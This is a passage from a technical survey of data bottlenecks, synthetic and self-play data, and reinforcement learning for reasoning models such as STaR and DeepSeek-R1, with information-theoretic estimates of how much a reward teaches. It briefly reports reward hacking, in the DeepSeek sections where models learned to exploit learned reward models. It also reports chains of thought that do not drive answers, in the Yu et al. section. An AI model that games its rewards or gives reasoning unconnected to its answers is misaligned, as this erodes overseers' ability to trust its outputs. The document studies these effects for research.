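Scarcity also varies by language. Chinese accounts for just 1.3% of web content (Stan, 2026, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*), and China's government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. A 1.3% share of 510 trillion tokens would be less than 7 trillion, before any filtering.

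Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data won't stop progress, but accepts that it is already slowing it. The paper distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality and its coverage, meaning the range of skills the data demonstrates. There is plenty of program code, for example, but little text that demonstrates good judgment in choosing research projects. According to the paper, scarce high-quality text made progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been, while RL and other new techniques kept up the overall pace. This is a judgment about what would have happened with more text, which no experiment tests directly.

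Forethought's case for continued progress rests mainly on better algorithms, which achieve the same capability with less data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* predicts that several obstacles will significantly slow the fastest scenarios. They disagree more about the size of the delay than about whether there will be one. Neither treats the number of tokens on the web as the only limit, and according to the original forecast, developers would probably find a way around it.

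### Text written by models

Models can produce any amount of text, but it is much less certain that a model can learn anything new from it. In 2024 OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues describe this as not far from the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl.

The main danger is model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. It is partly caused by sampling error. If a topic appears in one out of 1,000 documents, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the topic. A successor trained only on those documents cannot learn about the topic, and later generations lose more topics in the same way. Keeping human text in the mixture and making the generated data more diverse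 both reduce the problem.

Generated text can also present existing knowledge in new ways. A model may learn a fact more easily from many varied explanations than from a single document. Forethought notes that today's models learned about their own design from millions of tutorials, posts and programs, and that a newly invented technique would need a similar number of examples. Models could write those examples, but this would be expensive, and models often learn less from generated text than from human text.

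Synthetic data works best where a computer can check it. If a model solves a mathematics problem in 20% of its attempts, a program that discards the wrong answers leaves a set in which every final answer is correct. The checker adds information that the raw output lacked. RL with verifiable rewards also gets its training signal from automatic checks, and Silver and Sutton later made a broader case for learning from experience. The approach needs a supply of suitable tasks, which developers have since tried to generate too.

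### Learning to predict without human data

Other researchers ask how much of pre-training depends on human text. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained only on sequences from randomly generated artificial languages. Each sequence comes from a new language, so the model can predict the next token only by working out that language's rules from the tokens before it.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) let the training data develop along with the model. The team, mostly from Tel Aviv University and Stanford, began with two randomly initialized networks, a generator and a learner. The generator writes short programs in a minimal language that can in principle express any computation. Running a program produces a sequence of bytes, and the learner trains to predict each next byte, as in ordinary next-token prediction. The generator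 is trained by RL, with advantages calculated much as in GRPO.

The generator's reward is hard to choose. Rewarding sequences that the learner predicts badly would favor random bytes, which contain nothing to learn. The novelty-seeking game players had the same problem with television static. Cowsik and colleagues instead compare the parameter change that a sequence would cause with the change the learner has undergone since the halfway point of its training so far. The reward is high when the two changes point in similar directions. A sequence the learner has mastered causes almost no change, and noise tends to push the parameters in unrelated directions, so both receive low rewards.

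As self-play continued, the learner's predictions of text, images, speech and music improved steadily with compute, although neither network had trained on any of them. Progress was much slower when the programs came from a fixed random distribution. The generator found a program for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, whereas random sampling would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average. The learner could also learn simple tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples in its input.

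The experiments used small models, with fewer than 25 million parameters, and the team used some natural text and DNA to choose training settings. Artificial grammars designed to resemble language also prepared a model better for text and code than self-play did. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) tested several kinds of structured data and found that they sped up later learning, but none was as efficient as additional natural-language text.

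Cowsik and colleagues explain the limit by splitting the data term of the loss formula in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ.

D_u measures patterns common to many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting. D_c measures what they call contingent information, which includes facts about a particular world. Self-play increases only D_u, so D_c stays the same however long training lasts. A program might happen to print the name of a country's capital, but nothing in training would favor that name over any other. They write that facts about a world "must ultimately enter through interaction with that world", and they do not regard the method as a replacement for natural data.

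Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026) reports Tel Aviv University's view that such training may still help later systems learn more efficiently from real data. Self-play also need not start from random parameters. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that it may help a model already trained on natural text, once additional text has become expensive or redundant.

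## 2022 to early 2025: reward training produces long chains of thought

In 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google showed that a language model could learn from reasoning it had written itself (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, *STaR*). Models often do better on arithmetic and word problems when they write out intermediate steps, but paying people to write many example solutions is expensive. *STaR* needed only a few worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers.

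### STaR

STaR is short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". A program puts the worked examples in front of each question, and the model writes a chain of thought followed by an answer. The program discards every chain that led to a wrong answer and trains the original model on the rest by next-token prediction. The newly trained model then attempts the questions again, and the process repeats until accuracy stops rising.

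This is close to the policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1, where only the correct rollouts contribute to the gradient. Zelikman and colleagues point out this connection and say they took two shortcuts, using the model's most probable continuation instead of random draws and making several updates from the same batch of chains. STaR also has no baseline, so it ignores wrong answers, whereas GRPO makes them less probable.

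The loop stalls when the model cannot solve any of the remaining problems, just as GRPO stalls when every attempt in a group fails. The program then gives the model the correct answer as a hint and prompts it for reasoning that leads there. It removes the hint before training the model on that reasoning, as if the model had found the answer unaided. On addition problems, a model trained without hints generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next. With hints, the model learned several lengths at once, and a single round of training raised its accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%.

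The base model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| On correct answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

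The best CommonsenseQA score nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a GPT-3 model 30 times larger that was trained on answers alone. But the method needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. With GPT-2, an older and smaller model, the loop failed to start even on addition. The filter also checks only the answer, so a random guess passes 20% of the time on a question with five options. When Zelikman and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to collect more correct answers, more of those answers came with faulty reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

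### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI brought RL for reasoning to wide attention in September 2024 with o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The company said it had trained o1 with large-scale RL, and that accuracy rose both with more RL and with more time to reason about each question. It published neither the algorithm nor the training problems, and hid the full chains from users.

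*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on the 2024 AIME competition of 9.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o and 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of the difference came from RL, because they had no access to o1 as it was before reward training.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper describing its training recipe and released the resulting models. A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* that September. In the experiment most relevant here, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied RL directly to a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Guo and colleagues skipped the usual fine-tuning on example solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

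Guo and colleagues used a short template to prompt the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer, as checked by a verifier, and one for using the tags. The reasoning itself was not scored. They avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen models exploit them in long training runs, and they left out mathematical proofs because proofs are hard to check.

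Training used the GRPO algorithm, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. It ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts, and took a little over eight days on 512 chips. Excluding pre-training, this would cost about $202,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single attempt, and reached 86.7% when the model's most common answer over several attempts was counted. The first version of the paper reported 71.0% for a single attempt, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which works from that version. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH, another set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The base model therefore had plenty of successes to learn from at the start, unlike agents trained on Montezuma's Revenge.

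The responses also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. DeepSeek capped them at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, when it doubled the cap and both accuracy and length jumped.

### The "aha moment"

As training went on, R1-Zero more often checked its work, reconsidered earlier steps and tried other approaches. Guo and colleagues quote a chain of thought in which an intermediate version of the model stops partway through an equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and starts again from the original equation. They present this as evidence that a model with the right incentives can develop problem-solving strategies that nobody taught it.

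The count of ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

These counts are weaker evidence than they may seem. If they are totals per response, longer responses would raise them even if the model reflected no more often per word. The surge in "wait" also came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the cap on length, which may have contributed to it.

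### What DeepSeek had to repair

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model was also weak at tasks it hadn't trained on, such as writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek built its released model, R1, in four stages to fix these problems.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Preference for its answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
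| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| 1. Fine-tuning on thousands of edited chains | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| 2. RL on reasoning tasks | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| 3. Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| 4. RL on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

For the first stage, DeepSeek took correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero and had people and another model rewrite them in a conversational, first-person style. Guo and colleagues warn that R1's vivid reasoning style mainly reflects this editing and shouldn't be taken as a sign of human-like intelligence. The second stage added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the chains of thought easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

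In the third stage, DeepSeek went back to the base model, as STaR does in every round. It trained the model on about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, most of them sampled from the second-stage model, and 200,000 examples of other kinds. This set came to about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of what the model had read in pre-training. Imitation alone brought the base model to 78.1% on AIME, slightly above R1-Zero. Once RL has produced good chains, they can serve as ordinary training text.

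The last stage used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek applied the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use tended to teach the model to exploit them.

### Reflection before any reward

Guo and colleagues themselves give the base model much of the credit. Its pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they did not add such answers on purpose. They write that training on this data let the model produce plausible solutions, and that RL could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. This is close to the sharpening view, even though they call the reasoning patterns "emergent" in their abstract.

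*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already showed reflection before any RL. Given 500 MATH problems in R1-Zero's template, the base model wrote "Aha!", "Wait, I'm overthinking" and suggestions to verify the problem. Nearly all the other base models tested also reflected. R1-Zero did so more often, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate.

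Liu and colleagues' result is consistent with DeepSeek's word counts if the habit was present but uncommon before training. In that case RL did not create the habit, though it may have taught the model when to use it. A model's wording is also a poor guide to its behavior. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions a replication by Xie and colleagues in which the model learned complex self-correction without an "aha moment" ever appearing in its output.

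Liu and colleagues found another possible cause of the longer responses. The original GRPO divides each rollout's update by the number of tokens in the rollout. If two wrong answers have the same negative advantage, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 10,000, each token of the longer answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token of the shorter one gets. Training therefore favors long wrong answers over short ones. When they removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting longer and accuracy didn't fall. It is unclear how much this explains R1-Zero's longer responses, because the formula in DeepSeek's paper treats each response as a whole and doesn't show a division by length.

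The template can also distort the starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba mathematics model used in many replications, averaged 38.2% on five tests when given only the question, but 0.0% with R1-Zero's template. RL that starts with this template can produce a large gain just by restoring an ability that the template had disrupted.

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) traced which attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, took part in solving problems. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on written solutions activated many new heads, and most stayed active. GRPO on the same problems activated only a few at a time and later dropped many of them. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of existing pathways.

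The number of active heads is only indirect evidence, however, since a small change could still make a hard problem solvable. Tests of what the heads do were also inconclusive. Switching off some of the new heads in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Doing the same in a distilled 7-billion-parameter model raised its score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

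### Four habits

If RL builds on what is already in the base model, different base models should respond differently to the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, with identical RL on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Qwen improved far more than Llama.

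They traced the gap to four habits. Suppose the numbers are 3, 4 and 25 and the target is 79.

- Verification means checking a result, for example by working out 25 × 3 + 4 again.
- Backtracking means giving up on an approach that fails, such as starting with 25 × 4 = 100.
- Subgoal setting means choosing an intermediate aim, such as getting close to 79 with two of the numbers first.
- Backward chaining means working from the target, so that 79 − 4 = 75 leaves the simpler task of making 75 from 3 and 25.

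Qwen showed these habits before RL, and Llama largely lacked them. Gandhi and colleagues then primed Llama by briefly fine-tuning it on example chains containing the habits before RL. The primed Llama improved at least as much as Qwen. Priming worked about as well when the examples ended in wrong answers, so Llama can't have gained mainly by copying correct solutions. Further pre-training on mathematical web text selected to bring out the habits also made Llama improve as fast as Qwen.

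This supports part of the sharpening view, because in Llama the reward alone did not produce the habits to any useful extent, while a small amount of text did. It also means that a weak result with one family of models may be little evidence about RL in general, and that a strong result with Qwen may be due largely to Qwen's pre-training.

Even if a base model can already check its work and backtrack, it may almost never solve some problems until RL makes it do both reliably over thousands of tokens. Finding these habits in the base model therefore doesn't show that it could already reach the solutions. Testing that requires comparing the base and RL-trained models directly over many attempts, which researchers did later in 2025.

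### Do the chains do the work?

Because the reward depends on the answer, a model can be rewarded for a correct answer even if its chain of thought did not contribute to it. The discussion so far has assumed that the chain does contribute. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

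The first is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). A program cuts the chain off after each token k, forces the model to answer at once, and records the probability pₖ of the answer that the model gave after the full chain of T tokens. It compares each pₖ with p_T, the probability after the full chain:

CIR = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. CIR is therefore near zero if the answer is about as likely after the first few words as at the end, which suggests that the model had settled on the answer before it wrote the chain.

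The second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the chain makes sense on its own. A program deletes the answer from the chain and asks a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with steps missing.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle and exercise, each in a separate run. Accuracy generally improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. They then repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer without any reasoning text.

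On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that answered directly did about as well as those that wrote chains. On average they were even slightly ahead, by 5.3 percentage points. Where at least one measure was higher, training with chains had an advantage of 18 points. For a later experiment, Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures were close to zero, which gives an idea of the first group:

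- rotating a matrix, applying a series of operations to one, and a task on matrices of zeros and ones;
- counting the 1s in a binary number, and arithmetic on binary digits;
- small sudokus, the similar number puzzle futoshiki, and tsumego, which are problems from the game of Go.

In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on futoshiki ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

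The eight tasks also show that when a model's chains aren't useful, its accuracy can level off well below what is possible. With RL alone, accuracy reached about 30%. Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model before RL on up to 512 chains written by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out. With the larger sets, accuracy after RL was between 50% and 63%, and both measures rose sharply. As with Llama on Countdown, the model learned from a small amount of text a way of working that it had not learned from the reward. But these chains came from a stronger model and demonstrated methods for these particular tasks, so the model may have learned more from them than general habits.

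Rewarding the model directly for a high CIR or SR also made its chains more informative, but left accuracy about the same. More informative chains therefore do not always lead to more correct answers.

On competition mathematics, by contrast, the model relied more on its reasoning as it improved. On the hardest level of MATH, RL raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Among the 40 puzzle tasks, both measures rose reliably only on those where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. The models were small and could use at most 1,024 tokens for reasoning, a thirty-second of R1-Zero's first limit, so the results are weak evidence about chains as long as R1-Zero's.

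## April 2025: the case for experience as the next source of data, and how much a reward teaches

The best-known case for moving beyond human text is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a book chapter that David Silver and Richard Sutton released as a preprint in April 2025. Silver was the first author of the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers, and Sutton is one of the founders of modern RL. They predict that AI systems will come to learn mostly from experience, meaning data that an agent generates by acting in an environment and observing what happens.

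Their argument has three premises:

- Developers have already used most of the human data that can still improve a strong model, or soon will.
- Imitating people can make a system competent at many tasks, but probably can't make it superhuman in fields such as mathematics and science, because nobody has yet written down the theorems and inventions still to be found.
- Any fixed method of generating data falls behind as the model improves, whereas an agent's own interactions become more advanced as the agent does.

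They conclude that experience will become the main source of improvement and will eventually dwarf human data.

They give no figures for the first premise. Villalobos and colleagues expected public text as a whole to last until about 2028, so the premise is more plausible for the best mathematics and code than for text in general. The second premise needs qualifying too, because a model trained on the work of millions of authors may connect facts that no single person knew all of. Imitation therefore doesn't hold it to the level of any one author. But a reward can show which of the model's new combinations are right, and imitation can't.

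The third premise, that the data improves with the agent, holds in self-play. In general it requires the tasks to get harder as well, because a fixed list of mathematics problems provides no more signal once the model solves them all.

Silver and Sutton offer AlphaProof as an early example. It writes proofs in a formal language, and a proof checker verifies them. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, generated 100 million more through RL, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

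They also cite DeepSeek-R1 as a success for self-generated data. But they class STaR as a human-centered method, because experts supplied the correct answers it trained toward. R1-Zero's rewards in mathematics also depended on known answers, so by that standard it belongs only partly to the new era.

### From short episodes to long streams

Silver and Sutton want future agents to differ from today's language models in four ways. First, an agent would learn from a continuous stream of actions and observations lasting months or years, instead of from separate short conversations. A health assistant, for example, could follow a user's sleep and activity over many months and adjust its advice to long-term trends. A step that looks useless or even harmful at the time could still be worth taking for a distant goal.

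The agent would also act directly on its environment. Besides exchanging text with a user, it could run programs, operate a computer, point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

The agent's rewards would come from the consequences of its actions, which they call grounded rewards. If an expert rates cake recipes only by reading them, the agent can't discover a recipe that is better than the expert can recognize, but it can if people bake the cake and report how it tastes. Other grounded signals include exam results, heart rate, profit and the measured strength of a new material.

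A single measurement rarely captures what a user wants, so they suggest that a neural network could choose and combine several. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might weigh heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then be used to correct the network over time. A small amount of human feedback could thus direct a large amount of automatic learning, though they concede this wouldn't guarantee that the agent pursues the right goal.

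Finally, the agent would plan with a world model, a learned predictor of the results of its actions. They also expect it to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language. They argue that an agent that only imitates human reasoning inherits the mistakes in that reasoning. One trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and only experiments could have corrected it.

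Part of the essay's argument appeared earlier in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which argued for using "ordinary experience" rather than special training sets and human assistance, on the grounds that methods relying on human input typically don't scale with computing power. Silver and Sutton, who wrote the essay, have both since founded companies to pursue the idea. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round reportedly came to about a billion dollars, according to *Era of Experience* (2026). Sutton cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. He and his cofounder call synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

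RL on competition problems has few of these features, since each rollout is a short, separate episode that ends in a grade. Moving RL to the physical world would add a new limit, because experience there accumulates only as fast as events happen. Silver and Sutton point out that a drug trial can't finish overnight, and think this might slow the rate at which AI could improve itself.

### Informative experience

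An agent can produce any amount of experience by pressing buttons at random, as the programs that failed at Montezuma's Revenge did. Jiang therefore amends the argument, saying that the scarce resource is experience a learner can learn from.

Jiang views pre-training as exploration done in advance, an "exploration tax". This would explain why small models reason much better after distillation, which means training on solutions written by a larger model. If a small network can carry out the reasoning once it has seen it, it was already large enough. Jiang thinks it lacked the larger model's ability to find good solutions. He considers the alternative that RL works badly on small networks, but finds it unlikely because most of RL's successes before language models used very small ones.

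Jiang divides exploration into world sampling, which is choosing the tasks to learn from, and path sampling, which is choosing what to try within a task. In pre-training, only the choice of documents matters much, since one pass through a document exposes everything in it. In RL, each attempt shows only a small part of what can be learned from the task, so a developer has to divide the budget between more tasks and more attempts at each one.

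A budget of a million rollouts allows 1,000 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, or ten attempts at each of 100,000. If the model solves each problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, its chance of solving any given problem at least once is 63% with the first split and 1% with the second. But a model trained on only 1,000 problems may learn habits that work only on those. Jiang expects that researchers could work out the best way to divide the budget, much as the Chinchilla rule divides compute between parameters and text, though he had no curve showing what that division would be.

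His evidence that better path sampling helps comes from Procgen, a set of Atari-like games that generate new levels automatically. In earlier work, he and his coauthors combined an existing RL algorithm with a stronger exploration strategy, which doubled the algorithm's performance on levels it hadn't trained on. Language models mostly explore by drawing random tokens, sometimes with a higher temperature or a bonus for variety. He says attempts to do better have had few successes so far, possibly because the problem is very hard or the methods need too much compute.

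### Bits in a reward

Jiang suggests judging training methods by how much information they yield per unit of computation. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. The quantity has two factors:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample.

A sample is one item that supplies feedback, such as a token of text in pre-training or a whole rollout in RL. RL does worse on the first factor because the model may have to write thousands of tokens before it receives a reward.

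For the second factor, suppose that the task is to give a one-token answer, and that the model gives probability p to the right token. If training reveals the right token, the model receives −log₂ p bits, which is the pre-training loss with the logarithm taken to base 2. If training reveals only whether the model's own answer was right, the average information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

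H is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how uncertain it was beforehand.

| Chance of the right answer | Bits if training reveals the answer | Average bits from a pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 0.0002 |

The two kinds of feedback are equally informative at a 50% success rate and differ more as the task gets harder. At a success rate of 0.1%, a success carries about 10 bits, but 999 out of 1,000 attempts fail, and each failure carries only about 0.0014 bits. The same effect appears in GRPO when every rollout in a group fails.

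If a rollout takes 10,000 tokens and succeeds half the time, a million tokens of RL supply 100 rewards and at most 100 bits. At a 1% success rate, the total falls to about 8 bits. A million tokens of ordinary text supply about a million bits if the model's loss is one bit per token, a typical value according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025).

This is why it helps to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%. Pre-training raises them before RL begins, and developers often order problems by difficulty to keep the rates in a useful range. Self-play keeps them close to 50%.

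### A factor of up to a million

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied this kind of count to the leading models. He estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training from RL than from pre-training.

For pre-training, he starts from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Identifying one token takes about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11, and a model that also uses the context learns about 3 bits from each new token for most of its training.

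For RL, Ord uses the length of the rollouts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and 23,000 in the May 2025 version, so it received less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Agent tasks have longer rollouts. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, allowed OpenAI's o3 up to 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read. He guesses that about a million of these were output, which would mean less than one bit per million tokens. Text, at 3 bits per token, would therefore provide 30,000 times as much information per token as the mathematics problems and 3 million times as much as the agent tasks.

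The figure of 3 bits may be too high. Ord checks it against GPT-4, which he takes to have 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens. He counts about 30 bits of storage per parameter, which comes to 3 bits per token. But experiments that Thinking Machines Lab cites found that networks can store only about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have stored 0.2 bits per token, and RL on 10,000-token rollouts would still be about 2,000 times less efficient.

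Ord notes that his numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may learn less. Partial credit can put more than one bit into a reward, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Information also varies in value, and the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is worth very little.

If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pre-training for the same gain, its progress would begin later, but each further tenfold increase in compute would bring as much as before. However, RL's disadvantage grows as tasks get longer, as they do when developers train agents for days of work. For example, a month-long project that ends in a single verdict supplies only one bit of information for that month.

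Ord thinks RL succeeds by teaching narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's Atari programs became superhuman at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pre-training covered everything people write about, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, and new GPT models kept surprising even their makers with abilities nobody had aimed for. Ord expects fewer such surprises as RL takes up more of the training. The count of bits doesn't establish this hypothesis about future models, because a single bit can reinforce a habit that is useful across tasks.

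### Updates of a few bytes

If rewards carry so little information, the change that RL makes to a model should take little space to store. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) provides a way to test this. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 1, the lowest setting, B is a single column and A is a single row, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers.

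Thinking Machines Lab, in a study led by John Schulman, compared LoRA with ordinary training of all parameters. On large sets of written examples, LoRA's low-rank corrections ran out of capacity and learning slowed. In RL on mathematics problems, LoRA did as well as full training even at rank 1. The main RL experiments used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, because Qwen's pre-training included data that improves its mathematics, which would have made it harder to tell what the model had learned from RL. On a larger and harder set of problems, with a Qwen model, LoRA training also led to longer chains of thought with backtracking and checking.

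They had predicted this from the policy gradient, in which the advantage multiplies ∇ log π for each rollout. Computing ∇ log π doesn't require the reward, so any information in the update about which answers are correct must come from the advantage, a single number, and can't exceed that number's entropy.

One of their experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, which supplies at most 320,000 bits at one bit per rollout. A rank-1 correction for the Llama model has 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that much information. By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. Its base model was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which at one bit per token is almost 3 million times as much. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero's results. *Tina*, which used LoRA for RL on a model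 with 1.5 billion parameters, reports results competitive with other RL-trained versions of the same model.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, finds the strongest directions in each weight matrix and recombines them according to fixed random patterns. Training sets only the strength of each pattern, and many layers can share the same strengths. Reinforcement learning on just 13 numbers, stored in 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Fine-tuning the same 13 numbers on written solutions raised it to only 83%.

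However, the untrained score seems to depend on the set-up. For their experiments on harder problems, Morris and colleagues took the scores of the untrained and fully trained models from another study, where the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K. Part of the 15-point gain may therefore come simply from learning the expected answer format, so the harder tests are more informative.

| Parameters trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
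|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Training thirteen parameters produced about two thirds of the average gain from full training, and training 196 produced 87% of it. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training 392 parameters produced only 70%. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems.

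They suggest that the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change, for example toward longer answers. That fits the sharpening view, but the size of an update is weak evidence for it. Twenty-six bytes are 208 bits, enough to distinguish 2²⁰⁸ versions of a model, which may behave very differently.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a short proof that the number of bits of information a selection step adds does not limit how much it can improve the result. Using test results to choose the best of N finished training runs adds at most log₂ N bits, which is 3 bits for eight runs. But if one of two runs is perfect and the other is poor, a single bit is enough to pick the perfect one.

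### Why so few bits go so far

R1-Zero made its large gains on AIME with at most those 5.3 million bits. Anyone who defends the bit count has to explain how so little information could produce gains that large.

The most convincing explanation is that a reward carries much less information than pre-training does, but nearly all of it concerns success at the task. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting every word, including words that have no bearing on whether a solution is right.

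Morris and colleagues explain that training can pick out the relevant features of a rollout because only features that affect success correlate with the reward. Suppose a model checks its result in 500 of 1,000 rollouts, and checking raises the success rate from 40% to 60%. About 300 of the rollouts with checking then succeed, compared with about 200 of those without. If the model also opens half of its rollouts with "Okay", which doesn't affect success, about 250 rollouts in each half would succeed, and the difference would usually be below 32. Over many rollouts, the effect of checking adds up, while the chance differences from irrelevant habits largely cancel out.

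A written solution has no such marking to separate the features that matter from the rest, so the model has to learn the author's phrasing along with the method. Morris and colleagues think this is why fine-tuning on written solutions did so badly with 13 parameters. They add that the comparison might look different if the model wrote the solutions itself.

The problem of sparse rewards remains when a model trains on its own correct rollouts, as in STaR. Every token becomes a target again, but the model wrote those tokens itself and could have produced them without further training. The only new information is that the rollouts passed the check.

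This also explains why RL depends so heavily on pre-training. A few bits of task-relevant information can change how a model uses what it knows, but teaching it English takes vastly more. Developers therefore often add a stage called mid-training, which trains the model on text resembling its later RL tasks. For instance, ordinary web text contains few examples of agents at work, and without such examples the model's first rollouts might almost never succeed. To that extent, RL still relies on a supply of suitable text.

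It also suggests a different explanation for the breadth that Ord attributes to pre-training. Predicting web text already involves a huge range of tasks, so a pre-trained model may seem to generalize widely because it has had some practice at almost everything. RL might then teach broader abilities if developers rewarded a wider range of tasks.

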